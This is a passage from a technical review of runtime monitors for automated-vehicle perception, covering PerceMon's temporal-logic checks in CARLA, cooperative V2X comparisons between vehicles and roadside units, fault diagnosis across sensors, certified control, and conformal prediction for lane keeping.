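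PerceMon uses STQL, which comes from Mohammad Hekmatnejad's doctoral thesis. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) later presented STPL. An STPL formula can, for example, require some part of the image to lie inside an object's box in four successive frames. Neither STQL as PerceMon uses it nor STPL has a numerical robustness. Hekmatnejad and colleagues leave open whether a meaningful one exists for STPL.

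### How PerceMon processes a frame

Balakrishnan and colleagues connected PerceMon to the CARLA simulator through ROS, a widely used software system for passing messages between the parts of a robot. Each frame goes through five steps:

1. CARLA renders the scene and publishes the image from the car's camera.
2. YOLO, a neural network, detects the objects in the image.
3. The tracker DeepSORT predicts where each known object should be and matches the new boxes to these predictions.
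4. A small program converts the results into PerceMon's format.
5. PerceMon adds the frame to a buffer, drops the oldest frame and evaluates the formula.

The formula determines the size of the buffer. The formula's history is the number of past frames it refers to, and its horizon is the number of future frames. A requirement that compares the current frame with the previous one has a history of one and a horizon of zero, so the buffer holds two frames and the result is available at once. The cyclist requirement has a horizon of five frames, so at 20 frames a second its result for each frame comes a quarter of a second late.

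This set-up exposes the monitor to real perception errors because YOLO works from rendered images, unlike in the cruise-control study by Zapridou and colleagues. Balakrishnan and colleagues staged two difficult scenes, one in which a cyclist crosses a poorly lit road after sunset and another in which a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly steps into the road. They also added other vehicles to give the monitor more objects to check.

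### The requirement for consistent detections

The "consistent detections" requirement applies to every object that the detector reports with a confidence above 0.8 and away from the edges of the image. Such an object must also have been in the previous frame, with a confidence above 0.7:

$$\varphi_1 := \forall id_1.\;\Big(\big(P(id_1) > 0.8 \,\land\, \textit{inside}(id_1)\big) \Rightarrow \text{previous}\;\exists id_2.\,\big(id_1 = id_2 \,\land\, P(id_2) > 0.7\big)\Big)$$

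Here $P$ is the confidence, $\forall$ means "for all objects in the frame" and $\exists$ means "there is an object in the frame". The condition *inside* exempts objects that have just entered the camera's view.

Consider two frames:

| Object | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car 3 | confidence 0.91 | confidence 0.93 |
| Pedestrian 7 | not reported | confidence 0.86, middle of the image |

In frame 2, the car meets the requirement because its earlier confidence was above 0.7, but pedestrian 7 violates it. The pedestrian would have met it if reported in frame 1 with a confidence of 0.75, but not with 0.65.

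This violation could have several causes. The detector may have missed the pedestrian in frame 1 or reported a nonexistent one in frame 2, or the tracker may have given a known pedestrian a new number. The perception software may also have made no mistake, and the pedestrian stepped out from behind a van, much as in the second CARLA scene. The car should brake for a real pedestrian but not for a false detection, and the violation alone is not enough to tell which occurred.

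If the two frames are swapped, the pedestrian is present in frame 1 and missing in frame 2. The formula is then satisfied, because it covers only objects in the current frame. If the pedestrian returns in frame 3 under the same number, the monitor reports a violation then, after the gap has ended. If the pedestrian never returns, it reports nothing. This is the more dangerous case for a car about to drive through the place where the pedestrian was standing.

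Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote an STPL requirement that if an object detected with high confidence away from the frame's edges is missing from the next frame, another object must be hiding it. The monitor tests this by checking whether the two objects' bounding boxes overlap. The requirement covers the swapped frames only if the detector reported the pedestrian at least once.

### The requirement for smooth trajectories

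The "smooth object trajectories" requirement concerns the position of the boxes. An object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%:

$$\varphi_2 := \forall id_1.\;\text{previous}\;\forall id_2.\;\left(id_1 = id_2 \Rightarrow \frac{\text{Area}\big(B(id_1) \cap B(id_2)\big)}{\text{Area}\big(B(id_1)\big)} \ge 0.3\right)$$

$B(id_1)$ is the box in the current frame and $B(id_2)$ is the box in the previous one. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and runs from 300 to 400 pixels across the image. In the next frame, it runs from 360 to 460. The overlap is 40 pixels wide, or 40% of the box, so the requirement holds. If it ran from 380 to 480 instead, the overlap would be 20% and the monitor would report a violation.

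The formula divides by the area of the current box only, so it treats growth and shrinkage differently. If the box doubles in width and height around the old one, the overlap is 25%, which is a violation. If it shrinks to half its width and height inside the old one, the overlap is 100%, so the check would miss the change, even though software that estimates distance from box height would now place the pedestrian twice as far away.

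The formula above follows the requirement as Balakrishnan and colleagues state it in words. Their printed formula has "there is" in place of the second "for all". Any other object in the previous frame would then satisfy the condition, so the requirement could never fail when that frame contained two or more objects. Mistakes like this are easy to make. Hekmatnejad and colleagues call STPL formulas "rather complex even for experts", and some members of that group have been developing PyFoReL, a Python-like language for writing the formulas.

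The speed that the 30% limit allows also depends on the frame rate. A box 100 pixels wide may move 70 pixels between frames. At 20 frames a second that allows 1,400 pixels a second, but at 5 frames a second it allows only 350, which a cyclist crossing close to the car could exceed. Hekmatnejad and colleagues use a similar formula to check whether a camera's frame rate is high enough. Another of their requirements limits how much an object's confidence may fall within two seconds, unless the frame rate drops below 10 frames a second.

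CPS-VO's *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, a poster about the research project behind these logics, lists some of the open questions about choosing these limits, including how many frames a misclassification may last and how long the software should track a hidden object.

### Computing time

| Average number of objects | Consistent detections | Smooth trajectories |
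|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 µs | 7.3 µs |
| 5 | 14 µs | 23 µs |
| 10 | 540 µs | 630 µs |

These are PerceMon's average computing times per frame. At 20 frames a second, the car has 50 ms for each frame, so even 630 µs is little more than 1% of the available time.

The running time depends mainly on the number of object variables in the formula, such as $id_1$ and $id_2$, because the monitor may have to try every way of assigning the objects in a frame to these variables. With 10 objects, there are 10 assignments for one variable, 100 for two and 1,000 for three, so the running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. For a formula with two variables, doubling the number of objects should only quadruple the running time. However, the measured times rose by factors of 39 and 27 between 5 and 10 objects, and the paper does not explain why.

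Hekmatnejad and colleagues measured the effect for a formula with three variables, using their own program for finished recordings. For 25 frames, the computation took 0.06 s with 5 objects per frame, 0.44 s with 10, 2.4 s with 20 and 20 s with 40. Doubling the number of objects should multiply the time by eight, which is roughly what they found. Each frame of a busy junction with 40 road users would thus take 0.8 s to process, far too long for a moving car.

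This program is also slow on long recordings, because some formulas compare each frame with every later one. For one such formula, it took 16 s to process 100 frames of the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset and 64 s to process 200. PerceMon avoids this growth in running time by keeping only a fixed number of frames.

### What the checks found in recorded driving data

Balakrishnan and colleagues published computing times for the two CARLA scenes but did not report how many errors PerceMon found or how many false alarms it raised. Evidence that such checks find real errors comes from recorded data. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, 2019) used TQTL to check the detectors YOLO and SqueezeDet on driving videos. According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where several of the researchers worked, the most common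 errors were missed and misclassified objects, though the detectors also often reported objects that weren't there. In one case, the software mistook a cyclist for a pedestrian because the tyre looked like a thin vertical line from behind.

The number of violations a monitor reports depends on how strict the requirement is. Arizona State University's patent on TQTL, *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, includes a relaxed version of the cyclist requirement that also accepts a detected pedestrian whose box is centred less than 40 pixels from the cyclist's earlier position. The example video satisfies this version. The relaxation removes alarms about brief confusion between the two classes, but that confusion may matter for software that predicts a cyclist's path.

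Hekmatnejad and colleagues examined SqueezeDet's output on six successive frames from KITTI, a public dataset of recorded drives. SqueezeDet classified object 2 as a cyclist in the first two frames and as a pedestrian in the third, 0.04 s later. The object's boxes in the second and third frames overlap by 87%, so they almost certainly show the same person. The change in class violates a requirement that an object keep its class until it disappears. Neither PerceMon requirement would detect it, because neither refers to an object's class.

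Some of the track numbers in the same example are wrong. Object 3 is a pedestrian near the middle of the image in the first frame and a different pedestrian, about 350 pixels further right, in the second. The two boxes do not overlap, so the smooth-trajectory requirement fails even though each box is around a real person. A violation can therefore be caused by the tracker rather than the detector. Most of these formulas assume correct identities, which the patent describes as necessary for following objects through a video. Hekmatnejad and colleagues show how to avoid this assumption by matching objects of the same class whose boxes overlap, but this makes the formulas more complicated.

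They also applied their requirement for disappearances to KITTI's own labels, which researchers treat as correct when they train and test trackers. They found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of the 21 recordings. Checking one recording of 390 frames took less than 2 s and turned up three frames with such labels. The method seems well suited to finding contradictions in a dataset, because a person can look at each flagged frame and decide what is wrong, which there is no time to do in a moving car.

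*Safety Monitoring for Pedestrian Detection in Adverse Conditions* (Mallick, Ghosal and colleagues, 2023) uses PerceMon with TQTL's numerical robustness to compare two detectors on unlabelled dashcam clips. Once a detector reports a pedestrian with a confidence of at least 0.3, the confidence must stay above 0.25 for the next four frames.

| Conditions | Clips | Robustness, standard YOLO | Robustness, IA-YOLO |
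|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 4 | −0.25 in all four | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| Night | 6 | −0.25 to 0.29, negative in two | 0.18 to 0.58 |

IA-YOLO adjusts the image before detection, for instance by removing haze. The formula gives a robustness of −0.25 if the confidence drops to zero, so standard YOLO probably lost the pedestrian completely in all four fog clips. Ten clips are too few to estimate how often either detector fails, but the difference is large and consistent.

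### Errors that stay the same

All these checks rely on perception errors changing from frame to frame. If a detector missed a pedestrian in 10% of frames, independently, it would miss the same pedestrian ten times in a row only once in ten billion cases. But if it missed the pedestrian because of dark clothing at night, it would probably miss them in the next nine frames too.

A formula that begins "for all objects in the frame" does not cover a pedestrian whom the detector never reports, so both PerceMon requirements are still satisfied. Numerical robustness is even more misleading, because the minimum over an empty list is plus infinity by convention. A detector that reported nothing would therefore get the best possible score in the comparison by Mallick and colleagues. A detector that reported every pedestrian with a constant confidence of 0.1 would score 0.2, about the same as IA-YOLO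 in some of the night clips. The comparison is informative only because Mallick and colleagues chose clips in which they could see a pedestrian crossing.

For most of their formulas, Hekmatnejad and colleagues explicitly assume that the detector always detects objects and that each object has a unique identity, which keeps the formulas short.

The table shows how PerceMon's two requirements would respond to various situations, assuming confident detections away from the image edges.

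| Situation | Result | Is the perception output correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a pedestrian in every frame | satisfied | yes |
| Detector misses a pedestrian in every frame | satisfied | no |
| Detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian in every frame | satisfied | no |
| Software overstates the distance by 2 m in every frame | satisfied | no |
| Detector misses a pedestrian in one frame | violated when the pedestrian returns | no |
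| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | violated | yes |
| Tracker swaps two distant pedestrians | violated | boxes yes, identities no |

These checks are bad at catching long errors like those Kaul and colleagues found in real driving data. For the vehicle that BEVFusion missed, PerceMon could at best have reported a violation when the vehicle reappeared in the list, long after the warning was needed. AB3DMOT's phantom vehicle might have caused a violation in its first frame, but if it then stayed steady, it would have looked as consistent as a real car.

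If the track identities are right, the frame rate is high enough and nothing was hiding the object, a violation means that at least one of the contradictory reports is wrong, but the check does not show which one. When the requirement is satisfied, the reports are consistent with each other, but they may all contain the same error. The check therefore gives neither an error limit in metres nor a probability that the list of detected objects is complete. Engineers would need labelled recordings to estimate how often the requirement is satisfied even though the detector missed a pedestrian.

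A consistency check might have helped in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Hekmatnejad and colleagues write that several sensors had detected her, but the software did not settle on a single class and so could not predict her path. A rule against changing classes would have flagged the inconsistency, but the car would also have needed a safe response to the alarm, such as slowing down for an object of uncertain class.

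Training a detector to pass such checks could make the blind spot worse. One hoped-for use of the violations found in the 2019 study was to retrain perception software. This would help if the detector learned to recognise the pedestrian in every frame, but it could also pass the checks by learning to ignore the pedestrian in every frame. Retraining therefore needs correct labels, or at least a person to review the violations.

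The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, 2026) evaluates temporal formulas on embeddings instead of object lists. An embedding is a list of numbers into which a neural network converts an observation. The monitor uses conformal calibration to make the individual predicates more reliable. In tests on robot manipulation tasks, its results agreed closely with the true outcomes. It is unclear whether this would work in traffic, since an embedding can also leave out a pedestrian in dark clothing. Comparing the camera software's object list with an independent source, such as a lidar or a roadside camera, is a more direct way to find a pedestrian whom the software always misses.

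## Checking a vehicle's perception against other sensors, vehicles and roadside units

A pedestrian hidden from a car by a parked van may be in plain view of an oncoming car or a camera on the traffic lights. If these observers share what they detect, a monitor can look for objects missing from one car's list. Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues (2024) at the German Aerospace Center describe the design of such a monitor in *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, but they report no experiments, so evidence on how well it might work has to come from other studies for now. They propose to test it in the CARLA or SILAB simulator, with artificial faults such as missed road users.

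### What the observers exchange and compare

The design uses two standardised radio services. Vehicles and roadside units use the first, called collective perception, to broadcast data about the objects they have detected. A roadside unit is a radio station that passes on data from nearby cameras or lidars. Each detected object comes with confidence values for its existence, its class and measurements such as its distance. The second service reports the positions of connected vehicles, and of pedestrians and cyclists who carry a connected device.

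The monitor merges these reports into a common environment model, an estimate of everything on that stretch of road, and compares each vehicle's own list with it. If three cars and a roadside unit can all see the same spot, a pedestrian there should appear in all four lists. If the pedestrian appears in only three, the fourth observer has probably missed them. If only one car reports the pedestrian, it may have detected something that isn't there. The car with the suspected error could then hand control to a simpler fallback system. Castelino and colleagues do not define a numerical measure of discrepancy or say how many observers must disagree with one to overrule it.

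*Beyond Line of Sight* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to measure the discrepancy between observers' views of the road. Each observer marks the cells of a grid as occupied, free or out of view, and the discrepancy is the number of cells on which observers with overlapping views disagree. A vehicle that contradicts several others is more suspect than one that contradicts a single vehicle. The paper also proposes checking whether a vehicle could have seen the objects it reports from its reported position. It does not test how many errors these checks would catch.

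The number of conflicting cells measures the size of an error better than its danger. With cells 0.5 m wide, a missed car measuring 4.5 by 2 m produces 36 conflicting cells, while a missed pedestrian may produce only one. Antonopoulos and colleagues point out that one uncertain cell close to a vehicle can matter more than many far away.

The comparison also requires knowing what each observer could see. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) estimates each observer's field of view from its lidar data, so that a car's failure to detect a pedestrian behind a wall does not count against it.

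### Matching objects in space and time

Before comparing two lists, the software has to work out which entries describe the same object. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve*, divide this into three steps:

1. Alignment converts all positions to the same coordinates and the same moment.
2. Association groups reports of the same object. Their algorithm repeatedly joins the closest reports, but never two from the same sensor.
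3. Fusion combines each group into one position and speed, giving more weight to precise measurements.

Errors in the first step can cause errors in the second. If a car misjudges its own position by 2 m, every object it reports is shifted by 2 m, and a heading error of 2° shifts the reported position of an object 50 m away by another 1.7 m. If two observers then report the same vehicle at positions too far apart, the software counts it as two vehicles. The monitor treats this as a missed vehicle, even though both observers detected it.

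Mohammadisarab and colleagues measured how data sharing and sensor errors affect a car's ability to locate nearby vehicles. They ran more than 1,000 simulations of a motorway on which half the vehicles exchanged data, and counted a vehicle as located if the position error was below 5 m. Without errors, a car using only its own sensors located about 71% of the vehicles within 50 m, because other traffic blocked its view of the rest. With shared data, it located 98%. When the sensors had a position error with a standard deviation of about 5 m at a distance of 100 m, the car located 50% without shared data and 75% with it.

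Lost messages had little effect at short and medium distances. On average, 3.4 connected vehicles detected each object, and reports from 2.8 of them arrived. At 500 m, lost messages lowered the share of located vehicles by about 8%. Satellite positioning errors with a standard deviation of 2 m lowered it by about another 3%.

The positioning errors also created ghost vehicles, on average about one for every 50 m of distance from the car, and about four with the larger sensor errors. In the common model, a ghost looks the same as a real vehicle that the car has overlooked, so these errors could make the monitor raise many false alarms.

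Some senders also leave detected objects out of their messages to save bandwidth or because the data are poor. A monitor that treated every omission as a missed detection would report faults in perception software that was working correctly.

Neither simulation study tested delay. A car travelling at 15 m/s moves 3 m in 0.2 s, enough to disrupt the matching. The monitor can correct for this by assuming the car kept its speed. If the car was braking at 8 m/s², the remaining error is only 16 cm after 0.2 s, but it grows to 4 m after 1 s. Castelino and colleagues expect such errors to cause failed matches, and therefore false alarms and undetected faults. Discarding old messages would make the common model more accurate, but an old message might be the only report of a hidden pedestrian.

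Delay also affects where the monitor should run. A roadside or cloud computer does not compete with the driving software for processing power, but sending data there and back takes time. A monitor in the car responds faster and can observe more of the software's internal state. Castelino and colleagues favour using both, with sensor health checks run in the car and comparisons between observers run outside it.

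### False messages

A digital signature shows who sent a message but not whether its content is true. Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues (2021), in *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service*, warn that an attacker with valid credentials can report a false position or an object that does not exist. To counter this, *MATE* estimates how far to trust each vehicle and intersection sensor. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) notes that this kind of defence assumes the observers are not all compromised in the same way. The defence also works mainly where their views overlap, so a false report about an area that nobody else can see is hard to refute.

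IRT SystemX's *Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle* (2025) describes a French project, with Renault Ampere and other companies, that uses these checks on a real vehicle. The project checks whether shared data are plausible and consistent, and alerts a security system in real time.

### What more viewpoints and roadside units add

Antonopoulos and colleagues simulated a roundabout with one, three or six vehicles sharing data.

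| Vehicles sharing data | Area in view | Occupied cells found: no position error / 2 m error | Cells reported as occupied that really were: no position error / 2 m error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 82% / 72% | 94% / 74% |
| 3 | 64% | 92% / 80% | 83% / 68% |
| 6 | 86% | 94% / 81% | 88% / 70% |

The largest gain from sharing is in the area covered. It also helps find occupied cells, but a larger fraction of the cells reported as occupied are actually free. For a monitor, this means fewer missed objects but more false ones.

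A roadside unit adds a viewpoint that doesn't depend on which cars are nearby. Engineers can measure its position accurately once, which avoids the satellite positioning errors of a moving car. Castelino and colleagues suggest using roadside sensors as the main source for the common model. *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) proposes mounting them 4 to 6 m up on traffic signal masts, with every pedestrian and cyclist visible to at least two types of sensor.

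Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, tested a system in which roadside units maintain a digital copy of the intersection, fill in the blind spots of connected cars and coordinate the cars' movements. They report improvements in simulation and in trials at real intersections.

*Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections* (2026) describes a pilot in New York City that reviews dangerous encounters. In one near miss between a heavy vehicle and a bicycle, the usual time-to-collision fell below 1 s, but the value calculated only from movement along the heavy vehicle's heading stayed above cautious braking thresholds. A cyclist beside a heavy vehicle can be very close to it without being in its path. So even with a good view of the scene, the safety margin depends on how the monitor defines danger.

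Roadside sensors also make perception errors. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains that a system can do well on standard detection tests and still produce trajectories too unstable for identifying near misses. The causes include hidden objects, swapped identities and clocks that drift apart. A monitor that uses the roadside unit as its reference will attribute these errors to the car.

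### Finding the faulty module inside one vehicle

A car with a camera, lidar and radar can make similar comparisons without any radio messages. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, did this for the Apollo driving software in the LGSVL simulator. They compared the object lists from the camera, lidar, radar and the fusion module that combines them. Each of the six possible pairs gets three tests, restricted to the area that both can see:

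- The detection test fails if the two lists contain different numbers of objects.
- The position test fails if two matched objects are at least 2.5 m apart.
- The class test fails if two matched objects have different classes.

The detection test can miss errors that cancel out. If the camera misses a pedestrian but reports a nonexistent object elsewhere, the number of objects in its list is correct. The position test might still reveal the problem.

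A failed test shows that something is wrong but not which module is at fault. Antonante and colleagues therefore use a diagnostic graph, a network that links each of the 18 tests to the failures it could reveal. The graph contains 16 possible failures: a wrong detection, position or class in each of the four outputs, and a fault in each of the four modules. They compare three ways of inferring the failures from the test results.

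The deterministic method looks for the smallest set of failures that explains every failed test. Suppose the lidar and radar both report an object ahead and the camera does not. The two tests involving the camera fail, and the one between lidar and radar passes. A single camera error explains this, whereas the alternative requires both the lidar and radar to have reported an object that wasn't there. But if the camera and lidar had both missed a real object, the method would wrongly identify the radar as faulty.

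The probabilistic method allows for unreliable tests. For each failure a test covers, it has a detection probability $p_d$ if the failure is present and a false-alarm probability $p_a$ if it is absent. If a test with $p_d = 0.9$ and $p_a = 0.05$ compares a faulty camera with a healthy lidar, the probability that it still passes is $(1-0.9)(1-0.05) = 9.5\%$. An algorithm based on a factor graph learns these probabilities from labelled examples and looks for the most probable combination of failures given all the test results.

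The learned method trains a graph neural network to predict the failures directly. The network passes information between linked tests and failures, so the result of one test can affect its predictions for several modules.

Each method judged the 16 possible failures in 165 test samples. The table also includes two simple rules of thumb.

| Method | All judgements correct | Outputs only | Modules only |
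|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 96.5% | 82.0% |
| Blame the less reliable sensor, by a fixed ranking | 92.4% | 94.6% | 85.6% |
| Smallest set of failures | 91.1% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| Blame everything the failed test covers | 84.8% | 89.1% | 72.1% |

The factor graph beat the fixed ranking by 24 of 2,640 judgements. The samples within each simulated drive were also only 0.3 s apart, so many of them were probably similar.

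The high percentages for outputs are misleading because failures were uncommon. The published rates imply 146 failures among the 1,980 judgements on outputs, so a monitor that never reported a failure would have scored 92.6%. The factor graph found 98 of the 146 failures and raised 17 false alarms.

For the simpler question of whether any output was wrong, raising an alarm after a single failed test was correct in 89.1% of samples, compared with 88.5% for the factor graph. If a car only needs to detect when to slow down, the simple rule may therefore work just as well. Knowing which module failed is more useful to engineers and accident investigators.

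Antonante and colleagues also derive a bound on the average number of wrong judgements per sample, $h$, from the average $\hat h$ in $n$ test samples with $N_f$ possible failures:

$$h \le \hat h + N_f\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For the factor graph, $\hat h$ is about 1.07. With $n = 165$, $N_f = 16$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula adds 1.7, so the bound is about 2.8 wrong judgements out of 16. The bound requires independent samples from the conditions in which the car will drive. The samples used here were taken 0.3 s apart in ten staged scenarios, so they do not meet this requirement.

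The deterministic method is guaranteed to correctly identify up to five simultaneous failures if a test always fails when anything it covers is wrong. This limit falls to three if a test may pass only when everything it covers is wrong, and to zero if a test may pass whenever anything it covers is wrong. The experiments used the last assumption, so the method had no guarantee.

In another scenario, a deer crossed the road and the camera missed it. The radar detected it, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 s before the collision. At 8.43 m/s, the car needed only 1.4 s to stop. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but the lidar missed it too. The camera and lidar outputs now matched, with no deer in either, so the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. A car that resumed its speed whenever an alarm ended would have kept driving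 towards the deer.

### When sensors fail together

Suppose two sensors each miss an object in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, both miss it in $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.01\%$ of cases. Now suppose fog causes half of each sensor's misses and always makes both sensors miss together. Fog then causes joint misses in 0.5% of cases. The remaining misses coincide in only about 0.0025% of cases, so the joint rate is about 0.5%, or 50 times the rate under independence.

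| Per million cases | Independent errors | Fog causes half the misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor A misses the object | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Both sensors miss it | 100 | about 5,000 |
| Sensor A's misses revealed by comparison | 9,900 | about 5,000 |

The comparison now catches only half of sensor A's misses instead of 99%, even though neither sensor has become worse. A third sensor that fails in the same fog would leave the joint rate at about 0.5%. A third sensor unaffected by fog, with an independent miss rate of 1%, would lower it to about 0.005%. How the sensors fail therefore matters most, and engineers have to measure joint failures in fog, glare and other difficult conditions because accuracy figures for each sensor alone do not include them.

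A roadside camera helps when a van blocks the car's view, but the same fog may obscure both views. Software can also share a weakness. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two object classifiers trained on similar data, which may assign the same wrong class.

Antonopoulos and colleagues' formula for combining reports assumes that observers' errors are independent. Suppose a cell is equally likely to be occupied or free, and each of two observers is wrong 1% of the time. If both report the cell as free, the formula gives a probability of about 0.01% that it is occupied. With the fog from the example, the correct figure would be about 0.5%. The common model would therefore be far too confident in the conditions where both observers are least reliable.

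### Certified control

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, warn that a second implementation of a system adds less confidence than people often assume. They propose giving the main software the burden of proof instead. Before the car continues ahead, its main controller must submit a certificate, which contains the proposed action and selected lidar measurements as evidence that the road is clear. The lidar unit signs its measurements digitally, so the controller can choose which ones to submit but cannot invent them. A small monitor then checks three properties:

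- Distance: every submitted point lies beyond the car's stopping distance.
- Spread: the points reach the edges of a rectangle that covers the lane ahead.
- Density: the gaps between neighbouring points are below set limits.

Each lidar point shows that the laser pulse travelled to that point without hitting anything. If the pulses reach beyond the stopping distance and the gaps between them are at most 10 cm wide and 20 cm high, no obstacle wider than 10 cm and taller than 20 cm can be within that distance. This guarantee does not depend on what the main software detects.

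This division of work is useful in snow. A simple monitor that used all the lidar points would mistake snowflakes for obstacles, and one that filtered them out would be too complicated to verify. With certificates, the controller leaves out the points on snowflakes. If it also wrongly leaves out the points on a fallen branch, the certificate has a gap and fails the density check.

Jackson and colleagues tested their monitor on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted certificates when there was only confetti ahead and rejected them when the controller had filtered out the cables. The monitor had 32 lines of code, while the controller and its libraries had 2,162. The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code was correct, and used an automated solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points.

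If fog prevents the lidar from measuring the road ahead, the controller cannot fill the gaps and the certificate fails. The car may then be unable to drive in fog, but it doesn't treat missing data as a clear road. In the deer scenario, by contrast, the comparison passed when camera and lidar both missed the deer.

The approach depends on correct lidar measurements. It cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. A tall, thin pole could also fit between the lidar points. A bug in the controller can produce a bad certificate on an empty road and trigger needless braking, which may be dangerous in fast traffic.

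In *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues extend the certificate to individual objects. The controller groups the lidar points into objects, and the monitor checks that each group is connected and moves at a consistent velocity. This can reveal a pedestrian whom the controller has merged with a nearby car. Other checks cover gaps in the view, the height of the ground and the stopping distance to each object. In a CARLA scenario based on the Uber crash in Tempe, the monitor found the bicycle too close for the car's speed and would have ordered emergency braking. The checks do not yet allow for sensor noise or missing points, and they cannot detect when the controller has split one object into several.

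Another approach gives the monitor a simple detector of its own. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analysed a lidar algorithm that uses no neural network and established which obstacles it is certain to detect. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), this guarantee covers obstacles at distance $x$ that are at least $kx + b$ high, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. If $k$ were 0.01 and $b$ were 0.2 m, the detector would be certain to find an obstacle 0.6 m high at up to 40 m. The car would then have to drive slowly enough to stop within that distance.

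*Perception Simplex* (2022) uses this detector to override the main software when that software misses an obstacle. The detector cannot identify the obstacle, and the system can respond only with a full stop.

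## Predicting lane-keeping violations with statistical guarantees: a CARLA study

If a monitor gives its warning a few seconds earlier, the car may need only a small steering correction instead of a full stop. Lindemann and colleagues tested such a monitor in the CARLA simulator. Partway through a long left turn, it predicted how far the car would stray from the lane centre during the rest of the turn, and they used conformal prediction to bound the error of that prediction.

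### Two controllers and two requirements

The experiment reuses a set-up from *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022). A car drives through the turn at 20 km/h, starting up to 1 m to either side of the lane centre and up to 0.4 radians (23°) off the lane's direction. Random noise disturbs the steering, so every run is different.

The study compares two small neural networks that steer the car. The imitation-learning controller copies the steering commands of CARLA's built-in controller. The barrier-function controller uses a control barrier function learned from recorded drives of the built-in controller. This function of the car's state is positive in a safe region, and the controller picks steering commands that keep it from falling below zero.

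Lindemann and colleagues had 1,000 runs for each controller. They used 700 to train a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent neural network, to forecast the car's path from its path so far. Another 200 runs served as calibration data and the last 100 as test runs. With $c$ for the car's deviation from the lane centre in metres, the two requirements were

$$\varphi_1 := \text{always}_{[10,\infty)}\;(|c| \le 2.25)$$

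$$\varphi_2 := \text{always}_{[10,\infty)}\;\big(|c| \ge 1.25 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{eventually}_{[0,5]}\,\text{always}_{[0,5]}\;(|c| \le 1.25)\big)$$

Under $\varphi_1$, the car must stay within 2.25 m of the lane centre from 10 s onwards. Under $\varphi_2$, a car that is 1.25 m or more off centre must, within 5 s, begin a 5 s period in which it stays within 1.25 m. The 2022 study based the 2.25 m limit on the deviations of CARLA's built-in controller, not on a measured lane width, and *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) describes it as an empirical sign that the car is still in its lane.

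The robustness of $\varphi_1$ is 2.25 m minus the largest deviation after the first 10 s. If the largest deviation is 1.5 m, the robustness is 0.75 m.

### The direct method: one bound on the robustness

At a fixed moment in the turn, the monitor joins the observed path to the forecast and computes the robustness as if the forecast were exact. This gives a predicted robustness $\hat\rho$. For each calibration run, the engineers make the same prediction at the same moment and compare it with the true robustness $\rho$ of the completed run. The nonconformity score is

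$$R = \hat\rho - \rho,$$

so a positive score means that the prediction was too optimistic. With 200 scores and $\delta = 0.05$, the error bound $C$ is the score at position $\lceil 201 \times 0.95 \rceil = 191$. The true robustness of a new run is then at least $\hat\rho - C$ with a probability of at least 95%. The monitor certifies the run as safe if $\hat\rho$ is greater than $C$.

Suppose $C$ is 0.4 m. If the forecast path strays at most 1.5 m, the predicted robustness is 0.75 m and the certified lower bound is 0.35 m, so the monitor certifies the run. If the path strays 2 m, the bound is −0.15 m and the monitor does not certify the run. It cannot predict a violation either, because it computes no upper bound on the robustness.

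The scores will often be positive because steering noise makes the real car wander, so its largest deviation tends to exceed that of the forecast, which is a single smooth path. The error bound corrects for this without requiring a model of the noise. If the engineers change the requirement, they must recompute the 200 scores but can keep the same LSTM.

### The indirect method: one bound for each future step

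The indirect method bounds the error in the car's state instead. For each future step, the score is the distance between the forecast state and the true one, and conformal prediction turns the scores for that step into an error bound. The monitor then assumes the worst state within each bound. For $\varphi_1$, this means adding the error bound to the forecast deviation:

| Future step | Forecast deviation | Error bound | Smallest possible margin |
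|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m | 0.1 m | 1.15 m |
| 2 | 1.5 m | 0.3 m | 0.45 m |
| 3 | 1.3 m | 0.7 m | 0.25 m |

The forecast deviation is largest at step 2, but the certified lower bound of 0.25 m comes from step 3, where the forecast is less certain. The direct method would return a single number without showing which step it came from. For a requirement with several parts, the indirect method also shows which part the car may violate, and this could help the driving software choose a new path. The same error bounds apply to every requirement on these steps, so engineers do not have to recalibrate for a new requirement.

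Because all the error bounds have to hold at once, each of the $H$ steps gets a failure probability of only $\delta/H$. This makes the method expensive in data, since a finite bound from $n$ calibration runs requires

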